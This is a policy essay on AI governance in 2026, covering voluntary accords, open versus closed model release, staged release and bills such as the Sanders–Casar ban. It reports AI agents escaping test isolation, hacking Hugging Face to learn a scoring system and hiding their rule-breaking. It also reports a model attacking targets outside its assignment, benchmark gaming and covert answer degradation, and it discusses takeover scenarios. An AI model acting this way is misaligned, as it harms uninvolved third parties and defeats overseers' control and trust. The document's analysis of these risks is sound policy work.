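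This is a sensible structure, but each company would choose its own auditor, so it could replace a strict one with a lenient one without breaking its commitment. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or specify a common testing method. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but US law requires listed companies to be audited, and a public board has inspected the auditors since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

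Government agencies have since added some pressure. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, is investigating several AI companies under existing law. On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to recommend how the government should oversee AI. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Democrats in Congress doubted a task force could replace enforceable safeguards.

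Clayton's position is firmer than the accord's. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he says that developers are responsible if their AI products hack someone's website. The task force is considering whether to require developers to report such incidents. In one recent case, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing between May and August. A reporting law would help outsiders learn of similar failures even when a company would prefer not to disclose them.

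The accord had no clear dates until December. After a meeting on the 3rd, the White House said the companies had agreed to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then. An auditor hired in late December would have only about a month to examine a company's controls before its board committee meets. Clayton's task force must report to Trump by about 1 February, so it may have to decide whether to recommend binding rules before anyone knows how well the voluntary ones work.

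## The case for open release of model weights

Supporters of open release want to give everyone a copy of the weights, whoever owns the company that trained the model. Without open release, a private company under strict rules or a company half owned by the state would still decide who could use its models.

Open release would give the public no dividends and no vote on what the company built next, so it does little for someone who wants Sanders's $1,000 a year. It appeals more to people who fear depending on a few companies or governments for a technology they need.

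### Power, scrutiny, competition and independence

In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, calls for a "balance of power as the foundation of safety" and rejects the idea that AI is so dangerous that only extreme concentration of power can make it safe. According to TIME, he argued in 2024 that if everyone had similar models, governments and large institutions could use their greater compute to stop less sophisticated people from misusing them. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, replied that not all large actors are benevolent. A government could use the same advantage in compute to catch dissidents as well as criminals.

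The computer scientist Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons, but objects to letting a handful of companies decide who may work at the frontier. His example is an Anthropic policy under which its model could give worse answers, without disclosing this, to users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it. Open weights would prevent this kind of hidden change, because a downloaded copy stays the same until its user alters it.

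Outside researchers can also learn more from a copy of the weights than from a chat window. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that some research on how models produce their answers requires the weights themselves. With the weights, auditors can also check a developer's claims and attack the model with the same tools a criminal would use. Konwinski thinks safety depends on this kind of error correction, as it does in medicine and aviation. This is a strong argument for giving researchers the weights, but a developer could do that by approving them individually. Full release also gives access to people no developer would have thought to approve, and it is hard to say how much they would find.

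Another argument for open release is that it increases competition. If several firms can host the same model, they have to compete on price, as they did with DeepSeek R1. Smaller companies can build products on an open model without paying to train their own, and can adapt it to languages that the largest developers neglect. Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* reports that businesses have become more interested in open weights as their AI bills have grown.

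Open weights also protect companies and countries from being cut off. When the US government restricted access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, customers abroad had no copy to fall back on. After a rogue OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, the company defended itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restricted cybersecurity work, according to the Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). A hospital might also want its own copy so that it can keep patient records on its own computers. But a downloaded model doesn't improve by itself, so a country that lost access to new releases would gradually fall behind.

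### Bostrom on what to open, and when

Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that the value of openness depends on what a developer opens and when. He was writing mainly about the prompt publication of source code, algorithms and research findings, eight years before he proposed open global investment.

He thought that sharing existing code would let more people use it at little cost in the short term, and that the benefits would probably outweigh the harms. The medium term was less clear, because a company that can't profit from an exclusive idea may invest less in finding new ones. He thought a rule that makes every developer share might therefore reduce investment enough to slow progress, but a single developer's decision to share would leave its competitors' incentives largely intact and would probably speed progress up. Some companies would also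 publish for selfish reasons, such as attracting researchers who want to build a reputation.

Bostrom considered two long-term problems. The control problem is how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, and the political problem is how to get the people who control such systems to use them for the common good. He worried most that openness would bring competitors closer together just before one of them built a superintelligent AI. If the safety work on a finished system took six months, a developer with a nine-month lead could complete it and still be ahead. If openness had cut that lead to two months, a less careful competitor might release its system before the work was done. A close race would also discourage safety measures that made an AI slower or less capable.

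The effects of openness on the political problem were more mixed. Openness would make a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI. But if everyone had the same algorithms, the advantage would go to those with the most compute, often governments and companies that are already powerful. If instead the last missing piece were an idea, a small group could add it to everyone else's published work and win. Limits would also be harder to agree on in a world with many independent AI developers.

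Bostrom doubted that many AIs would keep one another in check, which is a problem for Zuckerberg's balance-of-power argument. Developers who built on the same code might all copy the same flaw, and their systems could fail together. Tse and colleagues describe a present-day version, in which a vulnerability in a popular open model spreads to products that other companies build on it. The model's maker can publish a fix but cannot make anyone install it.

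| What a developer opens | Bostrom's view | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Good in the near term, dangerous close to superintelligence | It spreads useful techniques but later makes the race closer |
| Safety methods | Good, if they reveal little else | Other developers can use them, and outsiders can find mistakes |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed | Society can prepare, but competitors may hurry |
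| Goals and governance | Generally good | Competitors have less to fear from a project whose aims they share |

These distinctions also affect nationalization. A government can take over a laboratory more easily if the laboratory discloses what its systems can do, because the government can then see when and where to intervene. But if the laboratory publishes its science and code, more groups in more countries can do the work, which leaves less for any one government to take over. Bostrom's analysis therefore gives a reason to expect that public know-how would make full state ownership less likely, at least by nationalization.

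Bostrom thought the danger would come late in AI development, so he considered a policy of publishing early and stopping near the end. Most of what a developer published years earlier would have spread by then even without publication. But a developer that can stop publishing whenever it likes has not made a credible promise to share advanced AI.

An open-weight release today may reveal less science than Bostrom had in mind, but it gives competitors a working model. If that model is well behind the leaders, its release should have little effect on the race between them. Bostrom's concern applies more to a model close to the frontier, especially if the developer also explains how it was trained. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is one example. The company published the weights in July 2026 along with a 47-page report on its training techniques and the infrastructure needed to run the model, according to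 The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*.

### Meta's changes of policy

OpenAI followed roughly the path Bostrom described, publishing freely at first and becoming more secretive later. Meta has changed direction twice.

Meta released its Llama models with open weights when few other large American companies did so. In July 2025 Zuckerberg cited risks from superintelligence and said the company would need to be more careful about what it open-sourced (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*). Business Standard gives a commercial reason for the change of strategy, the poor reception of Llama 4 that year. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta later admitted to using specialised, unreleased versions of Llama 4 to raise its test scores.

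In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, its first model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports that Meta already planned to release a version under an open-source licence.

Meta's return to open weights began on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a smaller model that can run on a personal computer with a single graphics card. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reports that Meta used the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets others modify the model and sell products based on it. On 15 October Meta released the weights of the much larger Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. But it kept its stronger Muse Wonder models on its own services, according to Arab 48's Arabic-language report *Meta makes Muse Spark available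 for download and local use* (2026).

The public got a capable model, but Meta did not release its best one. Commercial motives probably explain much of this. Constellation Research points to the rising cost of running AI and to customers who want more control over their models. A company behind the leaders may also have less to lose from releasing free weights than its competitors. Moonshot had moved from closed to open for similar reasons. According to Xu and Webster in *Kimi's Tightrope*, its first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company opened the later ones.

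None of this refutes Zuckerberg's argument about power, but Meta could change its policy again. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that he promised to let Meta's independent board approve the safety criteria for releasing models and check whether releases met them. That might prevent a reckless release, but it would not oblige Meta to release anything. Daly also objects in *The Future is for Everyone Meta* that Zuckerberg offers a false choice between control by an elite and distribution by Meta. Governments could instead require independent audits, make companies liable for harm, or fund public research.

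### Marginal risk

The most common objection to open release is that users can remove a model's safeguards and the developer cannot recall the model once it is released. Supporters reply that the model's marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds to what people could already do, matters more than the total harm people might do with it. Suppose 20 out of 100 criminals who try to write a certain kind of malware succeed with existing tools. If 21 would succeed with a new open model, releasing it adds one success, even if all 21 use the model.

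The Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI published a framework by Tse and colleagues in November 2026 that turns this idea into a procedure. A developer first compares its model with existing tools and closed models. If the model is more capable than the best closed ones, it should get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and monitoring after release. A model that only matches them needs standard tests, and one far behind them needs simpler checks.

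The developer then estimates the worst that a skilled team could do with the weights after retraining the model. Tse and colleagues consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could cope. The estimate can therefore change even if the model doesn't. For example, a model that helps with genetic design is less dangerous in a country where suppliers check every order of DNA.

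Finally, the developer puts the model in one of three zones. It can publish the weights of a green model with ordinary precautions. A yellow model needs a restricted or gradual release, and the developer should suspend the release of a red one. Z.AI released its own GLM-5.3 gradually. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then more users got access, and Z.AI published the full weights last.

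One difficulty is choosing what to compare a model with when judging how much risk it adds. A closed model may contain dangerous knowledge but refuse requests to use it. An open model with the same knowledge could add a lot of risk, because its users can remove the refusals. Tse and colleagues partly allow for this by treating an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

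Small increases also accumulate. If each new model raises the risk by 5% over the one before, ten releases raise it by about 63%, even though each looked acceptable on its own. The framework recommends that developers periodically review the total. Its lighter checks for models far behind the frontier need similar caution. As closed models improve, a model could be far behind them and still be the first open model with some dangerous ability. The red zone should catch such a model, but only if the developer tests for that ability.

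Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. Bostrom's argument about racing provides a possible mechanism, but it is theoretical and would be hard to test before superintelligence exists.

The procedure also relies heavily on developers to judge themselves, and one of the two organisations behind it makes open-weight models. Governments may not provide much of a check. According to two anonymous sources cited in the Straits Times report, the Trump administration told developers in August that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests.

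### Compute and licences

A more basic objection is that weights are of little use to people who can't run them. The Kimi K3 download is 1.56 terabytes. Herald Business' *Kimi K3 is open-source, but most users will still pay* reports that the model is too large for a standard computer, so most people will use it through Moonshot or another licensed company. These users may gain little over a subscription to a closed model.

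Open release has given users a choice of supplier. Muse Spark Open was available through at least seven hosting services at its launch, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026), so a customer who disliked one could get the same model from another. People can also run smaller models, such as Muse Glimmer, on ordinary computers.

Open release would still leave more power with whoever owns the most compute, because they can run more copies of an open model and have a better chance of training its successor. Konwinski wants to reduce this advantage with a research commons, in which universities, companies, governments and philanthropists would give researchers computing on the scale of a frontier laboratory. He accepts that it would not match the budgets of the largest private laboratories. With such a commons, open release would need some of the same public spending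 as a public laboratory.

The licence can limit the public's choices too. A company with revenue above $20 million a year must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before it sells access to Kimi K3 as a cloud service. Xu and Webster call this threshold "comically low", since nearly all cloud platforms that resell models exceed it. Companies can still use the model internally for free. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* describes a similar $20 million threshold for Muse Spark Open, while DeepSeek uses permissive licences with no such threshold. The Open Source Initiative has disputed Meta's use of the term "open source" for its models, according to TechTarget's *Zuckerberg's manifesto*.

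These terms weaken the reply to the objection about compute. If most people can only use a large model through a hosting company, and the maker can refuse that company a licence or demand part of its revenue, the maker still has some control over the price and who gets access. The terms also restrain law-abiding businesses much better than criminals. Tse and colleagues note that restrictions on use often disappear when people modify a model and upload it again.

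A permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 would remove most of this control but make it harder for the developer to recover the cost of training. Xu and Webster, who wrote while the US government was debating ways to block or discourage the use of Chinese models, warn that Moonshot's compromise also makes a ban easier to enforce, because it requires commercial agreements. An American company with its own copy of Kimi K3 might be able to keep using it, but a ban could easily stop a cloud provider that needed Moonshot's permission.

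## The case for closed or staged release

Supporters of closed or staged release argue that developers should widen access to a model only as the developers or a regulator check the risks. Their reasons are that some AI capabilities could help someone cause mass harm, that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards, and that nobody can recall its weights after publication. A licence can stop a cloud company from selling access to Kimi K3, for example, but it can't bring back the copies that people have already downloaded.

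Someone can hold this view without thinking that every open model is dangerous. Harris (2023), a former Meta employee and long-time participant in the open-source movement, accepts in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI* that some open models pose no threat. He would let developers publish weights if they could show that nobody could repurpose the model for serious harm.

### Why publication is hard to undo

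Harris worries most about organised groups with some money and skill, such as intelligence agencies, criminal syndicates and terrorist organisations. He thinks there are hundreds or even thousands of them and that very few could train a leading model themselves, but an open release gives all of them access to one.

Such groups could run the model on their own machines, where its developer could not monitor them, limit how much they generate, or fix weaknesses it discovered later. The safeguards inside an open model offer little protection. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) reports that someone disabled Llama 2's safeguards for about $200 in server fees.

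Removing a model from a website does little to stop its spread once people have downloaded it. GPT-4chan's creator made it by training an open model from the non-profit EleutherAI to produce hate speech. Harris writes that Hugging Face took it down after more than 1,500 downloads, but that copies remained available elsewhere.

A made-up example shows why this favours waiting. Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of containing an unnoticed dangerous ability that would cause $1 billion of damage for every month that criminals could use it. If the developer hosts the model and would notice the problem after two months, the expected damage is $100 million. If the developer publishes the weights and they remain useful to criminals for five years, the expected damage is $3 billion.

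Now suppose that six months of testing with trusted users would reveal the ability four times out of five. Waiting would reduce the expected damage from publication by $2.4 billion, to $600 million, and would be the better choice unless everyone else gained more than $400 million a month from having the weights early. If the chance of a dangerous ability were only 0.1%, that threshold would fall to $8 million a month, and early publication might easily be better. The argument for waiting is therefore much stronger for the most capable models than for small ones.

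A closed release isn't fully reversible either. The developer can publish the weights later, but by then customers and governments may depend on a few companies that have become hard to challenge. The example omits this risk, which supporters of open release would count as a drawback of waiting.

### Misuse and loss of control

An AI Frontiers essay distinguishes the danger that people misuse AGI from the danger that they lose control of it. On misuse, the essay argues that releasing AGI would erase the lead that the United States and its allies have over criminals, terrorists and hostile states in fields such as virology and computer security. Defenders could use AGI too, but the US government already employs excellent virologists, so it would gain less than its enemies. This is a reasonable point about a rich government, but it applies less well to a small company or a poor country with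 few experts, and Hugging Face had to use an open model to defend itself in July 2026.

Loss of control doesn't require a malicious user. The essay compares AGI to an invasive species such as the cane toad. An AGI system could earn money, rent servers, copy itself and eventually improve its own design, and almost any goal would give it a reason to do so.

Imagine that 10,000 well-meaning businesses each use a copy of the same AGI to manage their money, and the copies start to act against the businesses' interests. A company that hosted all the copies could shut them down together. If the businesses had downloaded the weights, each would have to decide whether to shut down its own copy, and those that kept using it might take customers from those that stopped. Even if 99.9% switched off their copies, ten would still be running.

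AI Frontiers argues that people might also lose control gradually, by handing more decisions to AGI because it can make them faster and more cheaply, until no human institution could reverse the change. It calls the replacement of humans as the dominant beings on Earth "virtually inevitable" if AGI is widely released. That claim is far too confident, because it assumes that AGI systems' interests will diverge from ours and that they will be able to redesign themselves within a few years. Nobody knows whether either assumption is true.

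Misuse and loss of control also call for different precautions. Vetting users helps against misuse, but not against a system that behaves badly for everyone. To prevent loss of control, someone would have to check the system before anyone, including the developer's own staff, ran it. A closed model might copy its own weights out of the laboratory, and then the developer's release policy would make no difference. AI Frontiers therefore goes further than closed release and concludes that nobody should develop AGI until they can definitely keep it under control.

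### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI tried staged release with GPT-2 in 2019, mainly because it feared that people would misuse the model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word of text from about eight million web pages, and the largest version could write several paragraphs of plausible prose. In February, OpenAI published a paper and the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters. It withheld the three larger versions, the training data and the training code.

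OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November. In the meantime, it gave the larger versions to outside researchers who studied how people might misuse them and how to detect their output.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported finding no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing, and the full version scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the previous version. Releasing the full version therefore seemed to add little risk. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector identified about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI thought this was not accurate enough to rely on alone.

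By then, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already published their own version of the full model. They released it in August, at the same size as OpenAI's, after using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI's staged release had kept a model of that size from the public for about six months.

It is hard to know whether those months prevented any harm. The delay may have given people time to prepare, or GPT-2 may have been too weak to do much damage. The second seems more likely, since no great wave of GPT-2 propaganda followed the full release. But OpenAI could not have been sure in February that the model was too weak, and releasing smaller versions first was a fairly low-risk way to find out. OpenAI released all of GPT-2 in 2019 and began withholding weights with GPT-3 in 2020, although Harris writes that its leaders decided in 2019 that it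 was too dangerous to continue releasing the weights of its GPT models.

### GPT-6 Astra

In 2026, OpenAI restricted what most people could do with GPT-6 Astra and kept the weights of every version private. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra would reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities, the highest in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous models. Under the framework's 2025 edition, a model reaches this level if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra its first model at that level.

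Two days later OpenAI began giving Astra to a limited set of organisations, and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT users and software developers over the following days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI plans to widen access and loosen the safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. Anthropic had restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview earlier in the year.

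The last step of GPT-2's release was permanent, but OpenAI can still withdraw access to Astra or tighten its filters at any stage. If the filters work, it can also give a security company the model's full capabilities without giving them to that company's attackers. However, OpenAI decides for itself how dangerous the model is, who joins the small group and when to let others in.

The restrictions also deal mainly with misuse. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reports that in 29.2% of runs the model completed a simulated attack on targets outside its assignment without being asked to, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Checking users' identities would not have prevented this. The filters might have, but the fewest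 filters apply to the users with the fullest access.

### From government tests to a ban

Writing staged release into law would give outsiders some say in these decisions. American developers can already share models with the government before release under a voluntary process that Trump created in June 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Three stricter proposals differ mainly in when the government would check a model and whether it could block the model's release.

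| | OpenAI's blueprint | Harris's licensing | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the government checks | Before public release | Before deployment | Before development and again before deployment |
| Power to block a release | No | Yes | Yes |
| Open-weight models | Same test as other leading models | No new releases until safeguards are hard to remove | Approval required above a compute threshold |

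OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, proposes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the testing body. CAISI is a government centre that already evaluates some models before release. Congress would make it permanent and give it more staff, money and access to classified computers. Once CAISI was ready, the most capable models would have to go through its tests before public release. Developers would also hire outside auditors every year, secure their unreleased weights and protect whistleblowers.

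CAISI could recommend changes to a model but not "approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and explain its response. This would give the developer some reason to follow the recommendations, because ignoring a published warning would look bad in court, and OpenAI says it does not want blanket protection from liability. But if CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. A government that disliked the tests could therefore make them ineffective by cutting CAISI's budget. OpenAI also wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks, including those in California, New York and Illinois, so the states could not fill the gap.

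Harris would let a regulator block models that failed its tests and revoke the licences of developers who repeatedly broke the rules. He would also pause open releases until removing a model's safeguards cost nearly as much as training a similar model. Removing Llama 2's safeguards cost $200, far below this standard, so the pause might have lasted a long time. His suggested thresholds for a higher-risk model include a training cost above $100,000 or more than 10 billion parameters. These now look too low, because as training gets cheaper, a $100,000 model becomes more capable each year but not necessarily more dangerous relative to the models already public.

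Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sources disagree about when they introduced it. MeriTalk gives 3 September 2026, but *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sanders' office that day, calls the legislation "forthcoming". The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that Sanders introduced S. 5493 in the Senate on 23 September and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day.

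The bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause advanced AI development until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. The pause would generally cover models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, though the department would adjust this figure every year. Developers could not train, modify or fine-tune these models, or deploy any they had not yet released. Read literally, this ban might stop a developer from retraining a model to fix a dangerous flaw.

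Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that after the pause, companies would submit their plans before developing an advanced model and get final approval before deploying it. People who recklessly broke some of the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the government could force a company to dissolve. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order the operator of a dangerous system to disconnect it from the internet or disable it. An American company would have to obey, but the order would not affect copies that people abroad had already downloaded.

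The ban on superintelligence itself would be permanent, and whether it covers AGI depends on its wording. An early summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applied the ban to systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which is close to the usual definition of AGI. According to The Standard, the introduced version covers systems that surpass people across most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. A system that only matched people might therefore be legal with approval, at least until its developer improved it.

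The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" abilities, which Roll Call says include helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans and modifying their own functions. Harris noted in 2023 that researchers had already observed deception in GPT-4 and in CICERO, Meta's program for playing the board game Diplomacy. Depending on how the department read the clause, it might ban not just superintelligence but also models that millions of people already use.

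In September, the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Their majorities improve the bill's chances of a hearing if Sanders and Casar reintroduce it in the new Congress. But most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, and overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators if all voted. Trump opposes such controls, and The Standard reports that his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models.

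Some people who share Sanders's fears don't support the ban either. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was necessary. Casar said others objected to a compulsory US pause without an international agreement. The bill would make seeking such agreements US policy, but the domestic pause would not depend on them.

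### Who gains from closed release?

Critics of closed release point out that it suits the companies that recommend it. Harris found that nearly all the rules he wanted for open models made sense for closed ones too, but he conceded that closed developers could comply much more easily. If a law required every developer to monitor its users, OpenAI could do so through its own servers, but a developer that had published its weights could not comply.

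OpenAI's blueprint would give closed models a less obvious advantage of this kind. It would prohibit federal agencies from using frontier models without a recognised safety evaluation, and evaluators would test each system with its safeguards in place. A closed model would get full credit for filters its developer controls, while an open model might get little because users can remove them. The blueprint also calls for stricter controls on chip exports, which would hinder OpenAI's Chinese competitors, and describes America's lead in computing as a safety strategy.

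A company's commercial interest in restricting release doesn't make the danger less real. A drug company profits from a ban on unlicensed copies of its medicines, and some of those copies may still be poisonous. But that interest is a good reason to be suspicious of the details when a company helps to write the rules. OpenAI, for example, accepts tests that would delay its models slightly but rejects a veto that might keep a product off the market.

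Commercial interest is a much weaker explanation for the Sanders–Casar bill, because the bill would stop OpenAI and Anthropic from training their next models. The AI company staff who endorsed it include an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer, according to the Los Angeles Times. Lawmakers could also reduce the advantage to closed developers by letting an independent body decide who gets access, as some tiered-access proposals would.

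### The Hugging Face break-in

The more damaging objection is that closed developers have failed to contain their own models. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of AI agents that it believed were isolated from the internet. The agents got online, coordinated with one another and broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that there were over a thousand of them and that they were looking for answers for their assignment.

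The evaluation organisation METR published a more detailed account in August. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It thought their main aim was to learn how the test's scoring system worked, not to steal the answers. Axios reported that the agents told one another they were breaking their supervisors' rules and tried to hide it.

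OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible for the attack until 20 July, a week after it ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. The attack had lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI later acknowledged that the agents had also accessed four other services, MeriTalk reports. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests, and Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company. In September, Altman said that OpenAI had "needed more time to catch up with safety, alignment, and security", according to Common Dreams.

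Supporters of closed release can reply that open weights would have made all this worse. OpenAI could stop its agents once it knew about them, but nobody could stop every copy of a published model. Closed developers can also slow down. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, although Sen. Bernie Sanders' office later complained that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to honour their promises to pause. In September, according to Reuters, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests.

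This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the incident supports open release, but a poor defence of leaving the decisions to closed developers. Staged release assumes that a model is reasonably safe while the developer is still testing it, but these agents did their damage during a test. The people they harmed had not chosen to use the model and could not have known about it.

Preventing another such incident would require rules that apply inside the laboratory, long before release. The Sanders–Casar bill would have companies submit plans before development begins, which might let an inspector question how a company meant to isolate its agents. OpenAI's blueprint is weaker. It requires companies to report serious incidents involving "deployed models", and a company could argue that a model in testing doesn't count. The blueprint also calls for outside assessors to review companies' monitoring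 and internal use of highly capable models, but only periodically. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, so an assessor who visited a few times a year would probably have missed it.

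## How far public models lag behind the frontier

A developer that keeps its weights private controls access to a capability only until someone else publishes a model that matches it. In 2026, public models usually took three to eight months to catch up, depending on who measured the lag and how.

### What counts as catching up

A lag is the difference between two dates. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculates it as

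gap = D − T

where D is the day an open model came out and T is the earliest day on which any closed model had scored at least as well. In June 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, so the lag was 3.4 months. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had scored 60. The lag therefore measures how old the open model's level of ability is, and leaves out how far the leaders have moved since.

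Estimates of the lag also differ because people count from different dates. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150.0, and Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, scored 153.5. The lag is eight months counting from GPT-5, which Kimi K2.6 beat, or five months counting from Gemini 3 Pro, which scored higher than Kimi K2.6.

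The estimated lag also depends on when it is measured. Suppose an open model comes out four months behind the frontier, and no better one appears for another three months. If the closed frontier keeps moving, the best public model will be seven months behind by the end of that period, and 5.5 months behind on average. Measuring the lag only on release days therefore gives a smaller figure than averaging it over time.

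### General ability

Epoch found that the best open models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results, and treated the open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations.

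The 5% rule is generous because it counts an open model as matching a closed one that is probably better. When Epoch required the open model to score higher, which is closer to what most people mean by catching up, the lag grew to six months. The average gap of 8 points also suggests that four months is too short. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

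Epoch AI had estimated a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points for January 2023 to October 2025. The later gap has a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points, so the difference is only weak evidence that open models fell further behind. Other tests suggest a much longer lag in the earlier period. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that Meta's open model Llama-3-405B took more than a year to match GPT-4 on the WeirdML benchmark.

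In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found a longer lag. It judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which was about eight months older. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. It assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. It then reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

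Open models did better in CAISI's next test. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 had similar general ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

Open models had not fully caught up with the closed frontier by 3 December 2026, although one widely shared chart had seemed to show that they would by the end of the year. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) extended the trend on the Artificial Analysis index and found that the lag would reach zero around that date. Dborin doubted the result because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

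Kimi K3.1 Pro was still far behind the best closed model, scoring 47 on the Artificial Analysis index compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article also warns that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as they lose access to advanced chips and to the answers of American models. Raschka's figure shows no sign of this yet.

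### Hacking ability

The lag in hacking ability matters most to people who need time to repair their defences. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated this lag at four to seven months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. In the first, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, some for beginners and some for experts. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

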